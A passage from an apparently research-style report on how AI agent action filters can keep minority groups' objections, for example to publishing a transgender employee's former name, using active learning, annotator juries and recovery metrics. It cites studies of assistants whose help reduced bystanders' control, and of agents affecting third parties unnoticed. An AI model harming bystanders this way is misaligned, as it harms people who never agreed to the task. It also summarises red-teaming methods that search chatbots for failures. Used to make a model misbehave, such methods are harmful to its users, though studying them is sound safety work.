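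### Prohibitions hidden by a confident model

More basically, uncertainty sampling never selects questions that the model gets wrong with confidence. In the earlier case where transgender people make up 1% of the pool, only 2.9% of all annotators would forbid publishing a former name, so a well-calibrated pooled model has an entropy of 0.19 bits. Any action on which the public is evenly split has an entropy of 1 bit and would be selected first. The pooled model already predicts the average annotator's view of publishing a former name, but it provides no information about the views of the people who would be harmed.

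*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) illustrates confident errors with a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. The classifier learns to judge by colour, so it confidently labels a white dog a cat, and active learning never selects the picture for a person to label. The paper's method searches only the model's confident decisions of the kind where an error would be serious. For the directory agent, those would be the actions it confidently permits. The algorithm groups similar cases and has a person check one from each group. It then selects more cases from the groups where errors were found, while still occasionally trying the others.

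The search works only if errors cluster and the recorded features can distinguish them. Lakkaraju and colleagues note that without such features, no method can do better than searching blindly. For the directory agent, the feature that matters is whether the employee has confirmed her name, and a personnel file may not record that.

A newer method looks for confident errors by comparing several language models. In *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), Ding, Gao and colleagues start with labels that a language model has predicted for each person, then decide which ones to replace with the person's real answer. A question's priority is roughly

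(s / M) × w × (U + ε)^(ρ − 1).

Here s is the expected squared error of the predicted label, M is the number of questions per person, and w is a fixed weight that the developer can raise for a chosen group. U measures, from 0 to 1, how accurately the data so far represent a person, and ε is a positive constant. When ρ is below 1, people whom the data represent poorly get priority. The main experiments use ρ = −5 and ε = 0.5, so a question for someone at U = 0.7 counts about 2.5 times as much as the same question for someone at U = 0.9.

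To estimate s, the method compares the first model's prediction with the average prediction of three others. Suppose the first model gives only a 5% chance that a transgender employee would forbid publishing a former name. If the other models put it at 90%, then

s = 0.9 × 0.95² + 0.1 × 0.05² ≈ 0.81,

and the question gets high priority even though the first model was confident. But if the other models also say 5%, s is about 0.05 and the system probably won't ask. The method can therefore find one model's blind spot but not one that all the models share, which is a real danger when they have learned from similar text.

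The experiments used synthetic preferences for fictional people, a random tenth of whom formed the priority group. The system could replace 20% of the predicted labels. In a collection of African profiles, the new method scored 94.4 out of 100 for accuracy on the priority group's labels, compared with 87.3 for choosing questions by uncertainty with the same group weights. Training on labels chosen by the new method also produced better predictions than training on labels chosen by the rival methods.

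Changing whom the method prioritised had much less effect on the trained model. Across four settings of the weights, its accuracy scores for people seen in training varied by at most 0.13 percentage points. The prioritised group was a random tenth of people, with no shared view for the model to learn, so a real minority might gain more. Still, directing more questions to a group doesn't guarantee that the trained model will work better for that group.

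### Scoring questions by what is at stake

None of these methods considers how much harm a wrong answer would do. A developer could build that into the choice of questions. The following score is only an illustration, not a tested method:

score = d × h × (1 + r).

The gap d is the predicted share of the affected group that would forbid the action, minus the predicted share of everyone who would. The severity of the harm, h, and its irreversibility, r, both run from 0 to 1, where r is 0 if the agent can fully undo the action and 1 if it can't undo it at all. The table applies the score to three changes to the staff directory, using invented figures.

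| Candidate action | Everyone who would forbid | Affected group who would forbid | Entropy | Severity | Irreversibility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a former name | 2.9% | 90% of transgender staff | 0.19 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.57 |
| List birthdays | 50% | 60% of older staff | 1.00 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Sort by first name | 30% | 70% of staff whose family name comes first | 0.88 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.04 |

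With uncertainty sampling, the question about birthdays would come first and the one about the former name last. The illustrative score ranks the former name first by a wide margin, because colleagues can't forget what they have read.

The weak point is d, because it depends on a prediction about a group whose views the developer doesn't yet know. A group model trained on ordinary directory entries might predict that only 5% of transgender staff would object. The score would then fall to about 0.04, no higher than for sorting by first name. The developer could use the highest plausible figure for the group instead of the best estimate, so a lack of data would raise a question's priority. A drawback is that small groups would then get many more questions. Keeping part of the budget for random questions would also be sensible, in case the group model is wrong in a way nobody suspects.

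The gap can also be negative, with outsiders seeing more harm than the group does. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, though they rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did. When the gap is negative, asking the group could prevent a wrongful ban imposed on its behalf.

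### Finding cases nobody has labelled

A score can only rank cases that the developer already has. If the agent's logs contain no example, someone has to produce one.

One source is community red-teaming, in which members of a group try to make a system do something they consider wrong. Adversarial Nibbler, for example, invites the public to find prompts that make image generators produce unsafe pictures. Staff could similarly test a copy of the directory agent on fictional personnel files, without exposing any real employee. Transgender testers would probably try the email thread early. *Just a strange pic* (2025) collected ratings of Adversarial Nibbler images from a diverse group of annotators, who rated harm to themselves more consistently than harm to others. Developers should therefore ask testers whether an action would harm them, as well as how they think it would affect others.

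Software can produce far more cases, but someone has to specify what to look for. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) tested methods that search for a specified failure by adapting each attempt to a chatbot's earlier replies. With a few thousand attempts, they succeeded 45%, 19% and 77% of the time on three tasks where fixed sets of test conversations found few failures or none. Once someone had identified revealing a former name as a harm, such a tool could find many ways to make the agent do it, but it would be much less useful for discovering that harm.

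Generated options can also leave out the one a minority wants. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that candidate responses sampled from a language model in the usual way under-represented some values, so people's choices among them couldn't teach a model those values. When the researchers deliberately generated candidates that differed from one another, the trained models won about 70% to 90% of comparisons, up from near chance. For example, if every directory entry shown to an annotator uses a first name from the file, the annotator's choice can't reveal a preference for asking the employee.

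The agent could also pause and ask affected people during a task. This would raise real cases when an answer matters, but only if the agent recognises them. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 tasks a day and a forbidden action comes up once in 10,000 tasks. If its trigger catches every such case but also stops 1% of ordinary tasks, the agent pauses about ten times a day but finds only one real case every ten days, which is about 100 false alarms per real case. People who receive that many pointless questions may start approving them without reading. A trigger based on the model's uncertainty would cause fewer pauses but miss forbidden actions that the model confidently classifies as allowed.

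The agent also has to ask the right person. Asking a manager whether an employee's name is out of date could reveal her transition. The employee can answer safely, but only for her own entry. She may be happy to have both names listed when most transgender colleagues would forbid it for themselves, so the agent shouldn't treat her consent as a rule for everyone.

### Whether hypothetical answers are reliable

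People have to judge imagined situations, unless an agent pauses during its work to ask them. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each participant explained which facts about patients mattered, then decided three cases aloud.

Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion during the interview, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgments. One participant first said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, then started to use them as a sign of quality of life. Some wanted more information, which they said might change their decision. Others applied rules that a simple scoring model would miss, such as treating a patient with one child the same as a patient with two because losing a parent is terrible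 either way.

The interviews don't show how often people would change their minds about a prohibition. The sample was small, and Keswani and colleagues chose two of the three cases because people in an earlier study had often reversed their answers to them. Forbidding an action may be easier than choosing which patient gets a kidney. Transgender staff may also have thought about former names for years, whereas most people have never had to allocate an organ. But these staff could be less sure about an unfamiliar action, such as an agent summarising old emails.

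Even random wavering could weaken a ban. Suppose that 90% of transgender staff would forbid an action on reflection, but each person has a 20% chance of giving the opposite answer when first asked. The share who say "forbid" is then

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

If a ban requires eight objectors out of ten sampled members, the chance of detecting the objection falls from 93% to about 50%, but if it requires six, the chance falls only from 99.8% to 91%. A high threshold may therefore require more consistency than people have when they face an unfamiliar case.

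The developer could reduce this noise by repeating important questions on another day and asking participants for their reasons. Participants should also be able to answer "it depends" and name the missing fact. If several transgender employees reply that it depends on whether the person has confirmed the name, a workable rule needs to include that condition.

### Asking a language model instead of people

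A language model can answer thousands of hypothetical questions in the role of a transgender employee, but Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, argue that its answers will tend to misrepresent the group. Web text seldom records who wrote it, so a phrase such as "non-binary person" often comes from someone outside the group. Training also rewards the most likely wording, which pushes the model's answers towards a single typical opinion even when the group's opinions vary.

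One study compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people across 16 identities. When asked what it's like to be a non-binary person in America, the models gave answers significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to non-binary people's own accounts in 16 of 24 comparisons. The models' answers were also less varied than people's on nearly every measure. The models often described non-binary life as a uniform struggle to have one's pronouns respected, while the participants included someone who uses both "he" and "they".

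Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson did not find this misrepresentation in labelling tasks, where identity made little difference to people's answers, and they consider replacing people more acceptable there. This gives little reassurance about prohibitions, because a minority's prohibition gets lost only when identity affects people's answers.

Newer studies support a limited use of simulated people. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared simulated respondents' predictions with the results of a later survey. The predictions ranked 22 questions by average answer fairly accurately, with a correlation of 0.71, and showed which questions would separate the groups on three of four demographic divides. But the simulated respondents agreed with one another much more than real people did, and they got some group differences wrong. For example, they predicted that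 Black respondents would keep their windows open for less time than White respondents, when the real difference was small and in the opposite direction.

Some evidence also suggests that the right persona helps. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) found that language models identified hate speech more accurately when playing a member of the targeted minority than when playing a member of the majority, for all six groups tested with simple personas. This shows that one persona works better than another, but it doesn't show that either can replace the group. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) had a model infer a set of mutually consistent answers for each persona. When used as examples, these answers worked as well as human answers on two benchmarks, although some were individually less accurate. But consistency alone can't reveal an objection the model has never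 encountered.

The method is probably least reliable for the people who most need protection. *Necessary for What?* (2026), an audit of simulated survey answers, warns that its results may understate how much simulation flattens small groups and people who belong to several groups. It also notes that collecting only one answer per simulated respondent can make a common attitude look nearly unanimous. In the pronoun example, where 34% of transgender staff would forbid the listing, a simulated panel might approve it almost unanimously, hiding the objection of people who have not come out.

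A safer use is to let the models suggest questions for real people to answer. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) describes a tool that invented absent stakeholders and listed points they might raise for a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. The invented stakeholders often included owners of small local businesses, and the students then asked an expert panel what the policies would cost such firms. Participants valued the new perspectives, but one warned that the tool could become a poor substitute for inviting more diverse people. Developers may not need demographic roles to generate these questions. When Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson asked models for a wide range of ideas, assigning them random personal profiles usually produced more variety than assigning them identities such as race or gender.

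Better models could reduce these errors, but they wouldn't give the people they imitate any control. *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (Kapania, Agnew and colleagues, 2024) interviewed 19 qualitative researchers, who used a language model to recreate interviews from their own studies. The model's stories at first seemed surprisingly similar to those of real participants, but the researchers later objected, among other things, that simulation removes participants' consent and agency. Transgender staff can refuse a question, challenge its wording or withdraw an answer only if the company asks them.

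### The burden on the people asked

The case for asking real people is strong, but the questions fall most heavily on those who would be harmed. *Interpretable Active Learning* (2017) warned that an active learner may question small groups disproportionately, and that the questions could harm them. When Ding, Gao and colleagues doubled the weight of their priority group and gave no extra priority to badly represented people, more than a third of the questions went to about a tenth of the people. On average, each member of that group answered at least four and a half times as many questions as each person outside it.

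The burden could be much heavier in a single workplace. Suppose a company has ten transgender employees and wants ten answers to each of 500 questions about them. Each employee would have to answer all 500, which would take 25 hours at three minutes per question. Some would spend that time imagining colleagues outing them. Herde and colleagues note that tired annotators may change how they answer or become reluctant to respond, so the data would probably be worse too.

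Pay varies widely in the studies that report it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson paid $12 an hour, while Keswani and colleagues paid at least $20 per interview, and more if it ran past 45 minutes. Participants in the Community Alignment dataset, collected for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, earned $28 to $90 an hour depending on education and country. Education is an odd basis for pay when the relevant expertise comes from having lived with the risk. A company that consults its own staff should at least count the time as paid work.

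Payment doesn't remove the distress, so participants also need to be able to refuse. Keswani and colleagues told people about the topic in advance, asked again for consent if they or someone close to them had undergone a kidney transplant, and reminded everyone that they could skip questions or stop. The freedom to refuse is harder to guarantee at work, where refusing may look uncooperative or reveal that someone belongs to the affected group. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes considering annotators' mood and fatigue when assigning questions. That could spare people distressing questions when they are tired or upset, but it would also give an employer a record of their moods.

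Leaving out the most upsetting cases protects participants but loses the rules they might have written for those cases. This happened when Bergman and colleagues excluded the worst conversations from STELA. A short written description can sometimes replace a realistic example. The developer can also spread the work by recruiting outside the company. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* recommends setting quotas for different groups and recruiting through several channels. The developer can also ask for a rule before asking for more labels. If ten people agree that the agent must never publish or forward an unconfirmed first name, the developer might not need to ask hundreds of questions about individual entries and emails.

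## Tests of whether lost protections come back

Ten people can agree on a rule in an afternoon, but their agreement doesn't show whether the finished action filter blocks what they meant it to block. Two numbers would show that. The recovery rate, R, is the share of lost objections that the system restores, where a lost objection is a case that the affected group forbids and the majority permits. The wrongful ban rate, W, is the share of cases that the group accepts but the system blocks anyway:

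R = P(system forbids | group forbids and majority permits)

W = P(system forbids | group accepts)

A group counts as forbidding an action when most of its members would forbid it. Neither number alone is enough to judge a filter, since one that forbids everything has a perfect recovery rate.

Most studies instead report accuracy, the share of all cases that a system gets right. Suppose researchers test the directory agent's filter on 1,000 actions. Transgender staff would forbid 30 of them. The majority would forbid ten of those 30 and nothing else, so 20 objections are lost.

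| Filter | Lost objections recovered (R) | Accepted actions banned (W) | Accuracy by the group's labels | Accuracy by the majority's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the majority | 0 of 20 (0%) | 0 of 970 (0%) | 98% | 100% |
| Recovers most objections | 15 of 20 (75%) | 15 of 970 (1.5%) | 98% | 97% |
| Forbids everything | 20 of 20 (100%) | 970 of 970 (100%) | 3% | 1% |

The first two filters are equally accurate even when scored against the group's own labels, because lost objections make up only 2% of the cases. Against the majority's labels, which most datasets treat as the truth, the filter that recovers nothing gets a perfect score, and each objection the second filter recovers counts as an error.

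The experiments on juries and group models didn't measure the recovery rate, R. Gordon and colleagues counted how many verdicts changed under the moderators' juries, but not how many of those changes restored an objection. Gupta and colleagues measured recall by group, which is closer to R but includes comments that the majority would also have called toxic. If a group calls 100 comments toxic and the majority agrees about 53 of them, a filter that copies the majority has a recall of 0.53 for that group and a recovery rate of zero.

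Researchers could calculate something close to both numbers from the data in *ModelCitizens*. It has 6,822 posts, each rated by three members of the group the post concerned and three outsiders. A post counts as "missed harm" if only the insiders found it toxic and as "amplified harm" if only the outsiders did. The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts. *ModelCitizens* also trained three Llama models, one on the outsiders' labels, one on the insiders' and one on the majority label across both groups. The models matched the insiders' labels on 669 test posts 72.3% of the time when trained on outsiders' labels, 74.9% when trained on the majority label and 75.2% when trained on insiders' labels.

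The gap between the last two is two posts. If the test posts resemble the rest, the two sides disagreed on about 184 of them, and the two models could have handled those posts very differently without much effect on accuracy. The comparison also favors pooled labels, since insiders cast half of the pooled votes, while transgender annotators would cast only a tenth of the votes in the directory agent's pool. Anyone who reran the models could calculate R and W from the existing labels, with the outsiders standing in for the majority.

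### Three models that lost the dissenters

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo trained three versions of BERT, an early language model, on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers had labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. The hard-label version learned only each post's majority label. The soft-label version learned the proportion of annotators who chose each label, so a two-to-one split became 67% and 33%. The per-annotator version used the same text layers for all annotators but had a separate prediction head for each of the 106 people who had labelled at least 50 training posts.

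| Result on the test posts | Hard labels | Soft labels | Per-annotator heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all posts | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.688 |
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.826 |
| Accuracy, disputed posts | 0.579 | 0.577 | 0.545 |
| Accuracy, disputed posts labelled offensive | 0.454 | 0.462 | 0.245 |
| Share of disputed posts where the model matched a dissenter | 0.291 | 0.308 | 0.307 |

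Overall accuracy differs by only 0.3 percentage points, although the per-annotator version did far worse than the others on disputed offensive posts. These scores apparently measure agreement with the majority label, so a low score on disputed posts doesn't necessarily mean a version failed to protect dissenters. The last row is more informative, and it barely differs between versions. Muhumuza and colleagues say the remaining predictions, roughly 70%, followed the majority, but their accuracy figures suggest 55% to 58%, so some predictions probably matched nobody's label. On either figure, keeping each annotator's labels separate during training did almost nothing to restore the dissenters' verdicts.

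The per-annotator version's last step helps explain this. To label a new post, it averages the probabilities from all its heads. Suppose one of the directory agent's ten heads belongs to a transgender annotator and gives a ban a probability of 0.9, while the other nine give it 0.2. The average is 0.27, the same as the population average, so the agent publishes the former name even though one head has learned the objection. A jury with reserved seats would avoid this by giving that head more weight.

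Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call jury learning the natural next test. They couldn't run it on HateXplain because the dataset records nothing about who the annotators were, so a developer can't reserve jury seats for any group. It's also unclear whether the individual heads had learned the dissenters' views, since the results cover only the averaged output. Scoring each head on labels that its own annotator gave to unseen posts would help show whether they had.

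Using a separate head for each annotator made the model less confident when it was wrong. On posts where annotators disagreed only about whether the text was hateful or offensive, its average confidence in its errors was 0.495, compared with 0.710 for the hard-label version.

The paper concludes that the remedy must come earlier, in how people label the data. That goes further than the evidence, which covers one dataset, one language model and no method that gives dissenters extra weight. The paper has better evidence that the dissenters weren't simply careless. HateXplain's annotators had highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 73.1% of cases where two annotators disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, the words both had highlighted made up at least 30% of the words either had highlighted. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different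 labels.

The share of predictions that matched a dissenter doesn't measure how often lost protections came back, because a dissenter could be stricter or more lenient than the majority and may not have belonged to the group that the post attacked.

### When a ban silences the group it protects

A filter meant to protect a group can also block that group's own speech. Members of some groups have reclaimed slurs that others used against them, and now use these words among themselves with pride or affection. A filter that reacts only to the word will block this use along with the hostile one.

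This problem is older than current language models. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, recall that the algorithm moderating New York Times comments ranked tweets by contestants on a drag queen television show as more toxic than tweets by white nationalists. Dialect causes similar errors. In *HierSentNet* (2024), a word typical of African-American English made one detector more than twice as likely as usual to flag a tweet. The detectors in that study also missed hate against women, homosexual people and refugees far more often than hate against Jewish or African people. A system that over-blocks one group's speech may therefore still fail to protect other groups.

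Dorn and colleagues tested how judgments of reclaimed slurs depend on who uses them. They turned tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles into 109 templates and inserted different slurs for LGBTQ+ people. Six gender-queer annotators judged the resulting posts, first assuming that the author belonged to the group the slur targets and then assuming that the author did not. They considered 15.5% of the posts harmful in the first case and 82.4% in the second.

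Five models, all now old, did badly on posts by group members. Whatever the prompt, at most 40% of the posts a model flagged were actually harmful. Telling the three language models that the author belonged to the group helped only a little. Adding worked examples with explanations helped two of them more. The researchers had chosen tweets that a toxicity classifier rated as highly toxic, so wrongful flags are probably less common on ordinary posts.

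The choice of test cases can also create misleading differences between groups. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for other groups. Eight of the 13 errors involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. When the wording was the same for every group, these differences largely disappeared. A low W may therefore mean only that the test left out things a group's members say to one another.

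### When the group disagrees with itself

Both recovery measures assume that a group has a single verdict. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* examined this assumption using 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: one against Black people, one against gay people and one against women. The researchers recruited annotators from the Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities through professional networks in AI. Fifty-four people filled in the first survey, 21 completed the annotation task and seven gave interviews. Among other things, the annotators were asked whether they would want a moderation system to report each post as hate speech if its author belonged to the group the slur targets, and if the author did not.

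The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is how often two annotators of the same post disagree, and D_e is how often they would disagree if someone shuffled all the answers at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less. Alpha was 0.15 for the LGBTQIA+ annotators, 0.06 for the Black annotators and 0.21 for the women. These figures appear to be averages over all seven questions.

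People can agree about most posts and still have a low alpha, because alpha measures agreement beyond chance. When the Black annotators assumed that the author was also Black, about 24% of their answers favoured reporting the post. Two answers drawn at random would then agree about 63% of the time. Alpha for this question was 0.17, which implies that the annotators actually agreed about 70% of the time.

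Each slur had only six to nine annotators, too few to establish a community's verdict reliably. If 60% of a community would forbid a post, a random panel of six would have a majority for a ban only 54% of the time, a tie 28% of the time and a majority against it 18% of the time. Chance would therefore partly determine a recovery rate based on such panels. The annotators also came from AI networks, and the researchers say that they weren't seeking a representative sample.

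The interviews still suggest that some of the disagreement is real. One transgender interviewee didn't reclaim the slur against gay people and saw it as a word that cisgender gay men had reclaimed. The same person asked whether removing a post to spare one reader would be worth the harm to others who use the word. A single verdict for LGBTQIA+ people would hide that conflict, since one member could consider a ban wrongful while another considered it a recovered objection.

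The study also compared the annotators' answers with scores from Perspective, the toxicity classifier that helped select comments for the jury-learning data. For the slur against Black people, the average gap between Perspective's score and the share of annotators who would report the post was 0.42 if they assumed a Black author and 0.14 if they didn't. Perspective's scores therefore matched the annotators' answers much better for posts by outsiders. For the slur against women, the gaps were 0.18 and 0.22, so the problem doesn't affect every community equally. The comparison treats Perspective's scores as probabilities, which may not be quite right.

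Replacing Perspective with language models hasn't solved this. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general-purpose models and four moderation systems on the same 300 posts. The systems' agreement with the annotators' majority, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is again chance. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use, giving it a W of 100%, though it was designed for a different task, screening requests to chatbots. All eight systems were well behind the best models available in late 2026, which may do better.

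Chance and Chang also tried adding a one-sentence exception for reclaimed language to the policy of ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model. On average, this lowered the model's estimated probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The change would reduce wrongful bans but also let more real abuse through.

An office agent could make the same mistake, although this extrapolates from posts to actions. If its filter blocked any message that mentioned gender identity, to avoid outing anyone, the agent couldn't send the transgender staff network's own invitations.

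### Agents' actions and deployed systems

No published study appears to have measured R or W for an AI agent's actions. Agent safety benchmarks do use human judgments, but often from specialists. Two product-operations professionals labelled the phone agents' outputs in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), and two internal annotators with experience of agent safety checked the verdicts in *LPS-Bench* (2026). Annotators often disagree here too. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators gave different safety labels to 32 of 160 agent runs (20%). Some of these disagreements may reflect an objection that matters to a particular group, but a label of "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't show whose objection it was.

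The closest study of actions, *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026), surveyed a wider public. The researchers had GPT-5.4 play characters of different races, genders and political views in everyday situations, and collected 506 situations in which the characters' choices differed by group. Then 500 American adults compared pairs of these situations and chose which one more urgently needed a review for bias.

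The participants cared more about high stakes, and about cases where every member of a group made the same choice, than about the size of the difference between groups. They also accepted some stereotypes. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this made women seem too fearful, while another found it realistic. Alexander and colleagues didn't select participants for being affected by a case, and didn't ask them what an agent should never do, so the results can't show whether a prohibition came back.

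People who never use an agent may have the most to lose from it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated assistants that helped one user in a small grid world. In 27% to 96% of the environments, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities, the help reduced a bystander's control over what happened. The transgender employee is in the bystander's position when a colleague asks the agent to compile the directory, and she might not find out what it did. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clear effects on third parties in 30 of the artefacts it examined, but these people rarely received notice or had a way to challenge the action.

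There also seems to be no follow-up study that asks affected people whether a deployed filter protects them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Conflict Analysis* (2026) comes closest, reporting the reflections of peacebuilders who had labelled social media posts to train classifiers for their own countries. The Sudanese annotators had worked through material from an active war, and the emotional weight of the work became clear afterwards. Several participants feared that governments could use the same tools for surveillance. Their comments are useful evidence of the burden that asking places on affected people, but they concern how the classifiers were made, not whether they made anyone safer.

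### An experiment that would settle the question

A better test would use an agent's actions and let the affected group judge the outcome. It could run in a simulated office with fictional staff, where the agent can publish, forward and delete records without exposing anyone. The experiment would have four steps:

1. Members of several affected groups write cases that worry them, and researchers add ordinary office tasks. The set also includes close relatives of the forbidden actions, such as listing both of an employee's names at her request.
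2. A panel that mirrors the general population supplies the majority's verdicts. Researchers divide each affected group's volunteers in two. One half provides labels, answers or rules for training, and the other half only judges the test cases.
3. Researchers build a filter with each method, using the same language model and the same budget for people's time. The methods include majority labels, averaged annotator heads, reserved jury seats, group weights, recovered rules, community-written rules and targeted questions.
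4. They report R and W for each group and each filter.

Training and testing should use different volunteers, because a model can otherwise score well by recognising people from its training data. The test cases should also include kinds of action absent from training, since a filter that has memorised a rule about directories might still wrongly forward an old email thread.

The most important comparison is with a more cautious filter. Suppose reserved jury seats recover 75% of lost objections and wrongly ban 5% of accepted actions. Researchers would lower the score at which the majority-label filter forbids an action until it also wrongly bans 5%. If that filter also recovers 75% of lost objections, tracking who objected has added nothing beyond what extra caution could achieve. If it recovers only 20%, the jury has restored objections that caution alone would miss. A second control would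 shuffle the annotators' group labels before filling the seats. If the jury did just as well, its success couldn't come from knowing which annotators belonged to the affected group.

The panels would have to be much larger than those in the reclaimed-slur study. If 60% of a group shares an objection, a majority of judges would vote for a ban about 85% of the time with 25 judges per case, compared with 54% with six. With 200 lost objections per group, the standard error of R would be at most 3.5 percentage points. With 1,000 accepted actions, a W of 5% would have a standard error of about 0.7 points.

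Each group would need to make at least 30,000 judgments. At three minutes per judgment, this would take at least 1,500 hours and cost at least $30,000 at $20 an hour. A large AI developer could easily afford this, but a small community might struggle to supply the time. Researchers could start with one or two groups and add more judges only for cases where the first few disagree.

In the last stage, volunteers from each group would spend several weeks in an office where the agent handles invented records about them. Researchers would then show them every action that concerned them, including those the filter blocked, and ask which ones they would have forbidden. Relying on complaints would miss actions the volunteers never knew about, such as the agent forwarding an email. If the volunteers would have forbidden many actions that the filter allowed, and the test cases included nothing similar,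 the measured recovery rate was too high, and those actions belong in the next round of testing.

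## When a group's objection should be enough to forbid an action

The recovery rate counts every restored objection as a success, which is right only if the affected group should have had its way. Political philosophers have long disagreed about whether being affected entitles people to a hearing (after which others may overrule them), to extra weight in the decision, or to a veto. Most of them had legislatures in mind, so applying their arguments to an AI agent is an extrapolation.

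### Bearing the harm

Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision has a right to take part in making it. The usual argument is that people should direct their own lives, and a decision that seriously affects someone's interests partly determines how their life goes, so they should share in making it. This gives them a say, though not necessarily a decisive one.

Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, examines the version of the principle that Robert Goodin defended in 2007. Goodin pointed out that we often can't tell whom a decision will affect until we make it, so he extended the vote to everyone it could possibly affect. Because an hour or a dollar spent on one thing could always have gone to something else, he concluded that, in principle, virtually everyone should have a vote on virtually everything. In the office example, the transgender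 employee would have a vote on the directory, but so would all her colleagues, most of whom would permit publication.

Goodin thought including unaffected people would do no harm, because with nothing at stake they would vote at random, their votes would cancel out, and the affected people would decide. Lagerspetz imagines 1,000 affected people voting alongside a million unaffected ones. Even if the million voted at random, they would defeat a unanimous thousand about 16% of the time, because random votes rarely cancel exactly. If 50.1% of the million voted against the thousand, their majority of 2,000 would always win. Lagerspetz objects that real people also vote on trivial interests, mistakes and prejudices. A colleague's wish for a complete directory is one such trivial interest.

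Giving more weight to the people most affected would reduce this problem. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) argues that a person's vote should count in proportion to how much the decision affects her. In its example, three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to a different person, who favours it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. If the votes count equally, all three proposals fail and nobody gets what matters most to them, but all three pass if votes are weighted by stake.

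The same weighting would ban publication of the former name if each transgender employee's stake were about seven times a colleague's. That ratio is plausible, because publication would disclose the name permanently, while a ban would only leave a gap in a directory. But if transgender people made up 1% of the staff instead of 10%, the ban would need a ratio of about 75, even though the harm to each of them would be the same. Proportional weights still let many small conveniences outweigh one serious harm. Angell and Huseby add that equal moral worth rules out sacrificing some people's vital interests for other people's benefit, except in extreme cases. Their formula doesn't enforce that limit, which is more like a prohibition than a weight.

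Weighting by stake also requires someone to measure the stakes. Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, warns that asking people to report their own would encourage them to exaggerate. He and Ana Tanasoca have proposed giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. Anyone who exaggerated their stake in one decision would then have less influence over the others. A transgender employee could save her votes for decisions about names, but only if she knew they were coming.

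The all-affected principle supports giving a group a veto only if nobody outside it is significantly affected. Lagerspetz stresses that if self-rule justifies including the people a decision affects, it also justifies excluding everyone else. But being affected is a poor guide to being wronged. An employee who loses a promotion to a better candidate is seriously affected, but nobody thinks she should be able to block the appointment. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* similarly objects that arguments for global democracy don't specify what is wrong with being affected.

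### Knowing more about the harm

A second argument draws on standpoint theory, which holds that people's social position shapes what they notice and which possibilities they consider. It also holds that members of a disadvantaged group may understand some harms better than outsiders do. If decisions improve when the people making them know more, those people should include members of that group.

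*Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, 2021) applies this literature to the groups whose judgments shape machine-learning systems, including the crowdworkers who label data. It distinguishes several ideas of diversity, which would produce very different juries for the directory agent. An egalitarian jury balances the categories, so six of its twelve seats would go to transgender people. A representative jury matches a chosen population, which would give them about one seat. A normic jury is more diverse the further it departs from a dominant group, so transgender people could hold most of its seats. In the earlier calculation, one seat almost never produced a ban and seven usually did, so a developer could keep a promise of "a diverse jury" with either result.

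A group's greater knowledge is a good reason to listen to it, and can justify giving it extra weight on factual questions, such as whether an old email signature would reveal a transition. It is a much weaker reason for a veto, because people can share what they know. Once transgender staff have explained why a former name is dangerous, their colleagues know it too, and any remaining disagreement is about how much the danger matters. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga also describe how representing viewpoints equally can make a group less reliable. When the evidence on a question is strong, choosing equal numbers of experts for each view gives unfounded views too much influence.

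They also criticise the "business case" for diversity, under which marginalised people must justify their presence by improving performance. The argument from knowledge has the same weakness on its own. If an annotator model learned to predict transgender people's judgments perfectly, the developer would no longer need to consult them for their knowledge. Anyone who thinks transgender people should still have a say must believe that their authority rests on something besides what they know.

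### Equal votes among unequal people

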